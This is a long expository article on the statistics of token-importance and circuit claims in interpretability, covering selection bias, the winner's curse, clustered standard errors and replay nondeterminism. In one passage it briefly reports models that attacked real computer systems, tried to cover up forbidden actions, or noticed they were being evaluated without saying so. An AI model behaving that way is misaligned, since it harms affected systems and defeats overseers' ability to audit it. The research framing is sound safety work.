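# Selective inference and the statistical validity of token-importance claims in interpretability

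## Token-importance claims and the statistics needed to judge them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model arrives at its output. For language models, the explanation is often a token-importance claim, meaning a claim that a few of the tokens in a text (the words and pieces of words the model reads and writes) matter much more than the rest. Researchers make similar claims about features, which are directions or units inside a model that they interpret as representing something, such as insecure code or a particular city. They don't know beforehand which of several thousand tokens or several million features deserve attention, so they search for them in the data. Selective inference is the branch of statistics that deals with conclusions about things found by such a search.

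### Score, threshold, analyse

In a common design, the researcher gives every token an importance score, keeps the tokens whose scores pass a threshold, and then describes or tests those tokens. Suppose a small model receives the question "What is 17 × 24?" and writes the response below. The response and the scores beside its tokens are fictitious.

`17` 0.3 · `×` 0.1 · `24` 0.1 · `is` 0.6 · `398` 1.4 · `.` 0.7 · `Wait` 2.6 · `,` 0.1 · `17` 0.9 · `×` 0.2 · `4` 1.1 · `is` 0.3 · `68` 0.2 · `,` 0.5 · `so` 1.9 · `340` 0.8 · `+` 0.2 · `68` 0.1 · `=` 0.1 · `408` 0.1

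The scores are entropies, in bits. At each position the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, 1 when two tokens share it equally, and about 2.6 when six do. A threshold of 1.5 bits keeps "Wait" and "so", words that change the direction of an argument or continue it. The apparent pattern, that the model's reasoning depends on words of this kind, would have been less clear with a threshold of 1.3 bits, which also keeps "398", an incorrect product.

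Entropy is one of several token-importance scores. An attention weight is the share a token gets when the model combines information from earlier positions to compute a later one. A gradient measures how fast the output changes under small changes to the numbers that represent the token. Mutual information with the answer measures how much the model's internal state at a token reduces uncertainty about the answer, and estimating it takes many responses. A replacement effect measures how far the output shifts when the researcher swaps the token for another. A sparse-autoencoder score measures how strongly one feature is active at a token. The features come from a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally at each position) as a combination of a few features out of many. Only the replacement effect involves changing the text and recording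 the result.

### Description, generalisation and cause

The claim "'Wait' and 'so' had the highest entropy in this response" describes only the tokens in that response. It requires no statistical inference, because entropy follows exactly from the model's probabilities and anyone who repeats the computation gets the same two words. Inference is needed when the score is itself an estimate. A replacement effect measured on ten sampled answers will differ from one measured on ten others, and the order of the tokens may differ too, so even the claim that a token "scored highest" is uncertain.

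The claim "High-entropy tokens tend to be words that turn an argument" generalises from this response to others that the researcher has not seen. It therefore needs inference and a stated population, which could be other responses to the same question, other questions, or other models. Results from one model may not hold for another. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) scores each word of a prompt by replacing it with its near neighbours in an embedding, a numerical map on which words of similar use lie close together, and comparing the model's answers before and after. The paper ranks words in this way for seven language models. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation, ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and was only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4. Noise in the scores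 pulls such correlations towards zero, so some of the disagreement may be chance. Still, on these figures, one model's list of important words is a poor guide to another's.

"'Wait' leads the model to the right answer" is a causal claim, because it implies that changing the token would change the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. In the paper's example, if a model's activations predict whether it will refuse a prompt, that is an association, and it supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from those activations. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows the effect of an intervention under the conditions tested. A counterfactual claim is about a single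 case, such as the claim that a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. Evidence for an association does not establish the effect of an intervention, and an average effect does not establish the counterfactual. An entropy score by itself provides evidence only of association.

*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026), a study of distillation (training a student model to match a teacher), shows how much a token's score can differ from its causal importance. The study screened 200 candidate tokens on which the two models' next-token probabilities stayed far apart, then removed each token in turn while the student was generating text and measured the change in performance. Only 7 candidates (3.5 percent) proved causally important on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3 (1.5 percent) on IFEval, a test of following instructions. For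 the great majority, the study detected no effect, though small effects remain possible. Entropy and word frequency would not have identified the 7 tokens either, because no predictor in the study had a correlation stronger than 0.07, positive or negative, with the effect of removal on MATH-500.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two failures that can undermine token-importance claims. Estimation error includes variation between datasets and random seeds, as well as missing corrections for multiple tests. Mismatch occurs when a researcher measures one quantity but makes a claim about another. More data reduces the variation, but scoring more responses by entropy cannot show that an association is causal.

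### One experiment in numbers

Suppose the researcher then tests "Wait" directly. She cuts the response just after that word and samples 100 continuations from the model, then replaces "Wait" with "So" and samples another 100. With "Wait", 74 of the continuations end in 408, compared with 60 with "So". These numbers are invented too.

She wants to estimate the difference between the two success rates that she would find with unlimited sampling. Her estimate is 14 percentage points, but another 200 continuations would give a somewhat different number. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the estimate over repetitions of the experiment. Here it is √(0.74 × 0.26/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100), or about 6.6 points.

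A null hypothesis states that there is no effect, which here means that the model reaches 408 equally often with either word. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the observed one in either direction. Under the null hypothesis, the best estimate of the common success rate is 67 percent, which gives a standard error of 6.65 percentage points for the difference. The observed difference is 2.1 times that, and the p-value is about 0.035. The usual convention is to reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so the effect is statistically significant. This does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3.5 percent chance of being true. When a null hypothesis is true, the convention limits the chance of rejecting it to 5 percent.

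A confidence interval gives the range of values for the target quantity that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from about 1 to 27 points, so the effect could be trivial or very large. The 95 percent, called the coverage, describes the procedure rather than any single interval. If many researchers each ran such an experiment and computed an interval this way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true difference.

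Even taken at face value, the result is an average. When "So" replaced "Wait", the model still reached 408 in 60 of 100 continuations, so the numbers can't establish whether this particular response would have gone wrong without "Wait".

Rauba and colleagues apply the same logic to whole answers. They sample several answers to the unaltered prompt and measure how similar they are to one another, to estimate how much the model's answers vary by chance. The null hypothesis is that answers to the altered prompt resemble the original answers as closely as the original answers resemble one another. For a clinical prompt, they listed the five words with the largest effects, and none was significant at the 0.05 level. They interpret this as a sign that the model is stable, but high p-values can also result from too few samples. The example also shows that a ranking by itself is little evidence that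 any word matters, since every prompt of five or more words has a top five even if none of them has an effect.

A confidence interval can leave out important sources of variation. Joshi and colleagues drew 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare the wording of each claim with the method behind it. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5 percent used words that admit a stronger causal reading than the method supports, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 44 to 63 percent. Treating the claims as independent would have given about 46 to 61 percent. The published interval is wider because it was computed by resampling whole papers, which allows for the tendency of claims from one paper to resemble each other. But it reflects only the variation that comes from which papers were sampled. When the same model classified the claims again in an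 automated run with a fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9 percent, below the interval's lower end. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the underlying findings are untrustworthy, because a word like "encodes" is often informal usage for "one can decode it from here".

### Choosing the target from the data

The 5 percent error rate and the 95 percent coverage hold if the researcher chose "Wait" before seeing any results of the experiment. Had she run it at all 20 positions and reported only the smallest p-value, she would have had a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰, for independent tests) of finding at least one below 0.05 even if no replacement had any effect. The effect she reported would also tend to be too large, a bias known as the winner's curse. Using the same data to choose a question and to answer it is called double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection*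 (2026), a review of the field, traces the concern to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1949 and quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (2026) explains that the p-value's error rate and the interval's coverage generally no longer hold when a researcher picks the target from the data and then treats it as fixed in advance. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) adds that the problem is growing as automated pipelines select features and models with little human supervision.

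Some interpretability researchers already account for selection. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides confidence intervals for causal claims about model components. It limits its basic guarantee to one quantity specified in advance and warns that the intervals become optimistic when someone scans many components and keeps the best. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a search of 1,089 candidate locations inside a language model for the one that best represents demographic identity, and its headline figures come from data not used to choose the location.

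Selection doesn't always invalidate a test, though. If the researcher picks "Wait" for its entropy and only then samples her 200 continuations, the continuations are new data, and a test of that one token keeps its 5 percent error rate. The test would be invalid if she chose the token because the continuations showed a large effect and then used the same continuations as evidence. The problem also doesn't arise when the tokens are chosen on theoretical grounds. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts that differ in a few decisive words, such as "the person with a green chair", which is ambiguous in its sentence, and "the person who had a green chair", which is not. It scored them by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. Because the design of the sentences fixed the decisive words, the results could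 contradict the hypothesis, and to a good extent they did. On two grammar tasks, those words accounted for at most half of the difference in perplexity between the prompts, although on the ambiguity task they sometimes accounted for all of it.

Judging a token-importance claim requires knowing whether the data behind the finding were also used to pick the tokens and, if so, what correction would make the stated error rates accurate. This matters in practice because AI companies now use interpretability to audit their models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has turned towards present-day safety work, including investigations into why a model attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section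 on internal representations that mediate destructive actions. According to an outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, the company used gradients to identify the causally important features of a sparse autoencoder. This method also involves scoring candidates and then selecting among them.

Large conclusions can rest partly on interpretability findings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from its alignment assessment, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to be present in its models, and interpretability is now one of the tools used in such assessments. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns a model's activations into readable text. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method pointed to cases where the model had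 registered that it was being evaluated but had not written so. The researchers then checked these findings with independent methods. Such checks help guard against a fault in one method, but they protect less well against selection if both methods are applied to the same hand-picked transcripts.

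## What varies when the model is fixed

One objection to using statistical inference here is that a trained model is a deterministic function. Its weights are fixed, so the same text always gives the same next-token probabilities. On this view, the entropy at "Wait" is a fact about the model and doesn't need a p-value.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) makes this view precise by treating an explanation as a statistic of a function. The statistic takes the function that the model computes, a probability distribution over inputs and one particular input, and returns a few numbers. The gradient at one prompt is such a statistic, and computing it involves no sampling. Bordt and colleagues worry about what the numbers mean. Methods meant to show which inputs matter for a prediction often give very different answers, so they can't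 all be measuring the same thing.

Their definition also shows where the objection stops applying, because one of its three components is a distribution over inputs. The average effect of "Wait" over all arithmetic questions is a fixed number, but a researcher with 200 questions can only estimate it.

### When the objection is right

Economists have the same problem with data that cover a whole country. A researcher with data on all 50 American states can calculate exactly how average earnings differ between two groups of them, so the standard error should be zero, as Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*. Researchers usually report a positive standard error anyway, which treats the states as a sample from some larger population. The effect of a higher minimum wage on earnings would still be uncertain, because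 the data include each state's earnings only under the policy it has.

A language model is easier to study than a state in this respect, because the researcher can run it on the same text with "Wait" and with "So". If the outcome is the probability of the next token, she gets both probabilities exactly, and their difference is the causal effect of changing the word. The objection therefore applies to some causal claims as well as to descriptions. It fails when the outcome is the answer at the end of a long sampled continuation, because she sees only some of the continuations the model could have produced. It also fails when the claim extends to other texts.

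She could also make the continuations deterministic by setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this to reduce noise, because it can change the quantity under study. In one example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from one third to one across the questions. Its average score is 2/3. At temperature zero, it gets a question right exactly when that chance was above one half, and the average rises to 3/4. Similarly, a word that raises the success rate from 60 to 74 percent may show no effect at temperature zero, since the model may reach 408 with either word.

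### What a repetition would change

The target quantity determines which sources of randomness matter. A researcher can identify them by imagining a repeat of the study and asking what could vary without changing the claim. In the table below, a seed is the number that starts a random-number generator and so determines, among other things, a network's initial weights.

| Claim | What a repetition would change |
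|---|---|
| The entropy at "Wait" in this response is 2.6 bits | Nothing, apart from rounding in the hardware |
| Replacing "Wait" lowers the success rate in this response | The sampled continuations |
| Replacing such words lowers the success rate on arithmetic questions | The prompts, the responses and the continuations |
| Any sparse autoencoder trained on this model would find this feature | The seed of the autoencoder |
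| Models trained in this way rely on such words | The seed of the model |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of why prompts matter even when nothing about the model is random. Two models answer 100 true/false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Another 100 questions of the same kind would typically move each score by about 5, so the second model is not reliably better. If someone cares only about these particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public, the second model is better and no inference is necessary.

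Most studies of replacement effects involve both prompts and continuations. With n prompts and K continuations for each, Miller gives the variance of the average score as

(V + S/K) / n,

where V measures how much the true success rate differs between prompts and S is the average variance from sampling on a single prompt. If the success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Going from one continuation per prompt to four then halves the variance, but even unlimited continuations leave a third of it, and only more prompts reduce that. For a claim about one response, V drops out and only more continuations help.

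Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions across many benchmarks and found that sampling noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On MATH-500, it was typically more than twice as large. A replacement effect is also a comparison on the same prompt, so sampling more continuations may be an easy way to improve the estimate there too, but Wang compared models rather than tokens.

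Confusing the two levels can matter for safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses an evaluation from the model card of Anthropic's Claude 2, in which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Users receive individual responses, but the rate per response can't be calculated from the card. For one of the four prompts, the model misbehaved in about half of its sampled responses.

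Claims about features also depend on chance in the training of the sparse autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features across seeds. Smaller autoencoders are more consistent across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8 percent of features had a match under another seed in an autoencoder with 512 features, compared with 54.5 percent in one with 32,768.

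Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the small language model GPT-2. For each feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. On average, about 75 percent did, but few features were near that average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Yet the unstable features together spanned much the same region of the model's activation space in every run. The claim that the model represents something in that region may therefore hold under a new random seed even when a claim about a particular feature doesn't.

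Varying the seed of the language model takes more compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares ten models of a billion parameters that differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data. The noise in their benchmark scores closely tracked the noise between the last checkpoints of a single training run (R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Saved checkpoints may therefore be a substitute for training new models, at least for benchmark scores. Importance scores can differ even between models that perform equally well. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) describes several networks with the same architecture that all classified an electrical signal correctly, but the same explanation method gave markedly different results for each. An auditor of one deployed model can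 ignore this source of variation because the claim is only about that model.

### Why 50,000 tokens are not 50,000 observations

A study of 100 responses with 500 tokens each has 50,000 token scores, but they are not independent. The model computes the probabilities for each token from all the tokens before it, so a hard question, an early mistake or a wordy style can affect hundreds of scores at once.

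Suppose each score has variance σ² and any two scores from the same response have correlation r. The variance of the average over the m tokens of a response contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The first factor, σ²/m, is the variance for independent scores. The second is the design effect, and dividing the number of tokens by it gives the effective sample size. For example, if r = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05 = 25.95, so 50,000 tokens contain as much information about the average as 50,000/25.95, or about 1,900, independent ones. The standard error is then about 5.1 times the value calculated by assuming independence. If 20 percent of the tokens pass a threshold, the 95 percent interval is 20 ± 0.35 percent under that assumption and 20 ± 1.8 percent after correction.

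Longer responses barely help, because with r = 0.05 a response of any length is worth at most 1/r = 20 independent tokens, and 100 responses are worth at most 2,000. Two hundred responses of 250 tokens have the same total length as 100 responses of 500 tokens, but are worth about 3,700.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. The actual value depends on the score, and a researcher should estimate it from her own data. Studies with other units of analysis give an idea of the range. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reports tests on 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171, which makes the design effect 5.15 and the effective sample about 1,716 responses. The published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, though the main effects kept the same direction after correction. Miller found a larger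 discrepancy in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the standard error was 3.05 times the naive one.

Correlation between token scores can also fade with distance. If it decays geometrically and ρ is the correlation between neighbours, n scores are equivalent to about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a response of 500 tokens is equivalent to about 167 independent scores, and this number keeps growing with length. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) applied this formula to 11,639 pairs of turns from 202 conversations between people and chatbots. ρ was 0.057 for measures of change from one turn to the next, but 0.928 for running totals, which reduced their effective sample to 435. A token score averaged over a sliding window would have a similar problem, because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens.

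Schessl then looked at 81 associations between such measures and signs of manipulation, all significant when every turn counted as independent. After correction, 34 (42 percent) were no longer significant. That percentage may not apply elsewhere, because the conversations came from only five users. Still, the correction did seem to pick out the more reliable findings. On conversations Schessl had held back, 57 percent of the measures that passed the correction replicated, compared with 30 percent of those that passed only the naive test.

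A simple remedy is to bootstrap whole responses. The researcher draws responses at random from her data, with replacement, until she has as many as before, recomputes the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error, and it includes the dependence because the tokens of a response stay together. If she sampled several responses per prompt, she should draw whole prompts. (For the same reason, a split into two independent halves has to go by prompt.)

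This correction can be too severe. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) describes a population of 100 clusters, all of which appear in the sample. The ordinary standard error is accurate in that case, and the clustered standard error is far too large. The clustered standard error would be right if the researcher had drawn those 100 clusters from a population of 1,000. Claims about tokens are nearly always like this second case, because they concern responses beyond those in the study. The design effect is also wrong for comparisons within a response. If every response contains both selected and unselected tokens, anything that raises all of a response's scores together cancels out of the difference between the two groups.

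### Rounding and the replay study

Rounding in the hardware can change a fixed model's output. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 101 if the two small numbers are added first. In a language model, the order depends on which other requests the chip is processing at the same time, and on whether the model reads a text all at once or generates it token by token. The resulting probabilities differ slightly, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and therefore the text that follows.

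Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured what this does to token importance. The score was a replacement effect like the one for "Wait", with K continuations after the original token and K after its most probable alternative. The usual way to sample them is to feed the text up to that token back into the model as a new prompt, on the assumption that this restores the state the model was in. Matteson tested the assumption with three passes:

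1. The first pass resumed from the intermediate results that the model had stored while writing the original response.
2. The second pass sent the same requests again, to see how much two supposedly identical measurements differ.
3. The third pass cleared the stored results and re-fed the text.

All three passes used the same random seeds for the continuations. Any disagreement therefore started with the arithmetic and not with a fresh sample.

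The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions, and the main configuration used 40 of them. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4-mini and SimpleRL-Zoo-7B, which is related to the Qwen model and was trained by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote eight responses per problem, and Matteson tested up to five tokens in each response, all at positions where the most probable token was less than 2.7 times as probable as the second. Two passes disagreed about a token if they differed on whether its effect was positive, negative or zero. Tokens with an effect of zero in every pass did not count.

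The table gives the rates of disagreement with the first pass. The last two columns give the Jaccard index for the sets of tokens that a researcher would select by keeping those with effects of at least 0.5 in either direction, a rule that imitates published methods for finding critical tokens. The index is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so 1 means identical sets and 0 means no overlap.

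| Model and continuations per arm | Disagreement, identical pass | Disagreement, re-fed text | Jaccard, identical pass | Jaccard, re-fed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 | 15.1% | 33.8% | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, 8 | 10.4% | 35.7% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, 16 | 23.0% | 36.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, 1 at temperature zero | 13.8% | 40.2% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, 4 | 9.1% | 35.4% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
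| Phi-4-mini, 4 | 20.8% | 48.6% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Qwen, 4, batch-invariant arithmetic | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Two identical passes disagreed on 9 to 23 percent of the tokens, even at temperature zero, where the continuations involve no sampling. Re-feeding the text raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Part of that increase comes from how tokens are counted, because re-feeding can turn a zero effect into a non-zero one, which adds tokens to the comparison. Among tokens with a non-zero effect in the first pass, the increase was 7 to 21 points.

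Most disagreements were between zero and a non-zero effect. The effect switched between positive and negative for at most 6.2 percent of all tokens compared. The errors also averaged out. In the main configuration, re-feeding shifted the average effect by −0.011, with a 95 percent interval from −0.029 to 0.006. This kind of noise therefore has little effect on studies that report averages over hundreds of tokens.

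Selection is more sensitive to error than averaging, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, but each one can add or remove a token at a threshold. The overlap between two identical passes is the most any replay method could achieve, and with four continuations it was between 0.63 and 0.88. Re-feeding lowered it to between 0.34 and 0.68. For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.34 means that they share only about half of their tokens. Whenever the two selections differed on a token, at least one of its two estimates lay within 1/K of the threshold, which is the most that a single continuation can change an estimate. Tokens selected because of a favorable error are also subject to the winner's curse.

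To check that rounding was the cause, Matteson repeated the experiment on ten problems with batch-invariant kernels, low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever else the chip is doing. All three passes then agreed on all 395 tokens. These kernels are somewhat slower. Researchers who don't use them can run a second identical pass to see how much of a result is noise, which takes only one more batch of requests. The percentages apply to close calls on one kind of problem, with one program for running the models and one type of chip.

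Perfect agreement between passes does not make the estimates accurate, because each pass reused the same random seeds. A token with no effect can still have an estimated effect of 0.5 by chance. Suppose that success is a fair coin flip after either token. With four continuations per arm, an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction requires the arms to differ by at least two successes. Adding the successes in one arm to the failures in the other is equivalent to counting heads in eight fair coin flips, and the arms differ by at least two when that count is at most two or at least six. This happens in 74 of 256 cases, or 29 percent. The figure is 7.7 percent with eight continuations per arm and 0.7 percent with 16.

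With four continuations, nearly three in ten irrelevant tokens would pass. Repeating the selection with batch-invariant kernels and fixed seeds would pick the same irrelevant tokens every time, giving a Jaccard index of 1. With fresh seeds, the index for two selections made up entirely of such tokens would be about 0.17. These figures assume the worst case, in which the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds nine times in ten whichever token it has, the share that passes with four continuations falls to 7 percent.

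### How much circuits change with the data

Matteson kept the problems and responses the same within each comparison. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) instead varied the data used in circuit discovery. A circuit is a small set of connections between a model's components that is supposed to carry out a particular task. To find one, researchers replace each connection's value with its value from an altered prompt and score the connection by how much the output changes. They average the scores over a dataset and keep the connections that pass a selection rule. Méloux and colleagues state the procedure's assumed target, which is a connection's expected score over the whole distribution of prompts and alterations.

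For GPT-2 small, they first computed the scores exactly. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half its mean. The objection about deterministic functions is correct for each score, but the average over a dataset still depends on which prompts the dataset contains. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5 percent of the mean, which is manageable. But most researchers use faster gradient-based approximations, and for those the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

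They then ran the whole discovery procedure repeatedly with one of these approximations, on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The tasks were to identify the indirect object of a sentence, to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and to complete a year with a later one. They bootstrapped the prompts 100 times in one experiment, and generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts in others. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. An index of 0.561 means two circuits of 20 connections each share about 14.

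Results varied widely around the average. On the task with years, the bootstrap index was 0.42 for the base version of Llama and 0.33 for the instruction-tuned version. For GPT-2 small, it was 0.67 on indirect objects and a perfect 1.00 on verb agreement, where the circuit consisted of a single connection.

New datasets changed the circuits less than the bootstrap did, which is odd because a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise. But the comparison may be misleading, because the two experiments seem to differ in more than the type of resampling. On the indirect-object task, the base Llama model's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on only 15 percent with new datasets.

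Changing the method changed the circuits even more. For the instruction-trained Llama on the task with years, two configurations produced circuits with an index of 0.086, although each disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of prompts. Results like this raise the question of identifiability, meaning whether the evidence could identify a single circuit even with unlimited data. Another experiment varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small and produced 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only 7 appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits.

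Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They give bootstrap figures for eight combinations of model and task, and only the circuit with one connection meets that standard. The index treats all connections alike, so a low value can come from a circuit in which some connections are stable and others change. A researcher can easily tell the two kinds apart by also reporting how often each connection was in the circuit. She could do the same for tokens by repeatedly drawing new continuations and printing, next to "Wait" and "so", the share of repetitions in which each passed the threshold.

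## How selecting by a score biases what is measured next

Tokens close to a threshold tend to pass it when the error in their score is positive. Errors that cancel out over all tokens therefore don't cancel out over the selected ones, and any later measurement that contains some of the same error will be biased too.

### The winner's curse and double dipping

Suppose the researcher runs her experiment on "Wait" at all 20 positions of the response and reports the position with the largest effect. Let θᵢ be the true effect at position i and Xᵢ its estimate. For a position she fixed in advance, the average of Xᵢ over many repetitions is θᵢ. For the winning position, which can change from one repetition to the next, the estimate exceeds the true effect on average. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018) explain that this bias, called the winner's curse, arises because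 a candidate is more likely to win when its estimate is too high.

Their argument for two candidates shows that the bias is present whatever the true effects are. If one token's estimate is fixed at x, the other token is selected only when its estimate is above x, so the low part of its distribution is missing from the repetitions in which it is selected. In those repetitions, its estimate is too high more than half the time, even if its true effect is the larger one.

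The bias grows with the number of candidates. If no replacement has any effect and the 20 estimates are independent, the largest is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. This average rises to 2.51 for 100 estimates and 3.24 for 1,000. With the standard error of 6.65 points from the earlier experiment, the average for 20 estimates is 12.4 points, so an estimated effect of 14 points would be unremarkable for the best of 20 positions. Biases can be about this large in real data. When Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on incentives for charitable giving, their corrected estimates for the best-performing incentive were below the lower end of the conventional confidence interval.

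Double dipping, which means using the same data to select something and then to analyze it, doesn't always cause a bias like this. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) explain in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that it distorts the results whenever they are not independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis, meaning that the chance variation that influenced the selection also influences the results.

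### The size of the bias

The bias is easiest to calculate when there is nothing to find. Let Z be a token's score and Y the follow-up measurement, both pure noise from a joint normal distribution and both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their correlation is r, then

Y = rZ + √(1 − r²) × W,

where W is further noise, independent of Z, with mean 0. Selecting tokens by Z leaves the average of W at 0, so the average of Y among tokens that score above a threshold c is r times the average of Z among them.

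That average of Z is the integral of zφ(z) from c upwards, divided by the probability 1 − Φ(c) of scoring above c. Here φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Because zφ(z) is the derivative of −φ(z), the integral equals φ(c), and

E[Y | Z > c] = r × φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)).

If a study keeps the top 5 percent of 1,000 tokens by score, the threshold is c = 1.645, where the density is 0.103, and 0.103/0.05 = 2.06. The 50 selected tokens then have an average follow-up of 2.06r, although the average over all tokens is 0. An ordinary test treats the 50 as a random sample with a standard error of 1/√50 = 0.141, so the expected z statistic is 2.06r/0.141, or about 14.6r. This reaches the usual cutoff of 1.96 when r is 0.134. At r = 0.14, the score would account for only 2 percent of the variance in the follow-up, but about 53 percent of such studies would report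 a significant average instead of the intended 5 percent.

The table shows how these numbers depend on the threshold.

| Tokens kept out of 1,000 | Average follow-up | Expected z statistic | Correlation at which z reaches 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67r | 8.4r | 0.23 |
| 50 | 2.06r | 14.6r | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.75r | 17.5r | 0.11 |
| 200 | 1.40r | 19.8r | 0.10 |

A stricter threshold increases the bias but leaves fewer tokens, so an ordinary test is less likely to find the bias significant. More data makes a significant result more likely without reducing the bias. With 100,000 tokens and 5,000 kept, the average follow-up is still 2.06r, but the standard error is a tenth as large, so a correlation of 0.013 is enough for significance. Bootstrapping whole responses doesn't remove the bias, because it corrects the standard error and the bias is in the average.

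The factor of 2.06 applies to normally distributed scores. Many scores are instead skewed, with most tokens near zero and a few far above. In an exponential distribution, which has this shape, the top 5 percent lie on average 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the bias is 3.0r if the follow-up rises linearly with the score.

### What the follow-up shares with the score

Real tokens differ in their true effects as well as in their errors. The follow-up measurement is the target quantity plus an error. The correlation between the score and that error is the r that determines the bias. A correlation between the score and the target quantity is a genuine finding.

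**The follow-up measurement is the selection score itself.** The researcher keeps tokens whose estimated effect is at least 50 percentage points, then reports their average effect from the same continuations. With four continuations per arm and a success rate of one half, irrelevant tokens that pass with a positive effect have an average estimated effect of 57 percentage points, although their true effect is zero.

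Entropy is different because it has no sampling error. If a researcher selects tokens by entropy and reports their average entropy, the number is correct. But a finding that the model spreads probability over several words at these tokens would only restate the selection rule.

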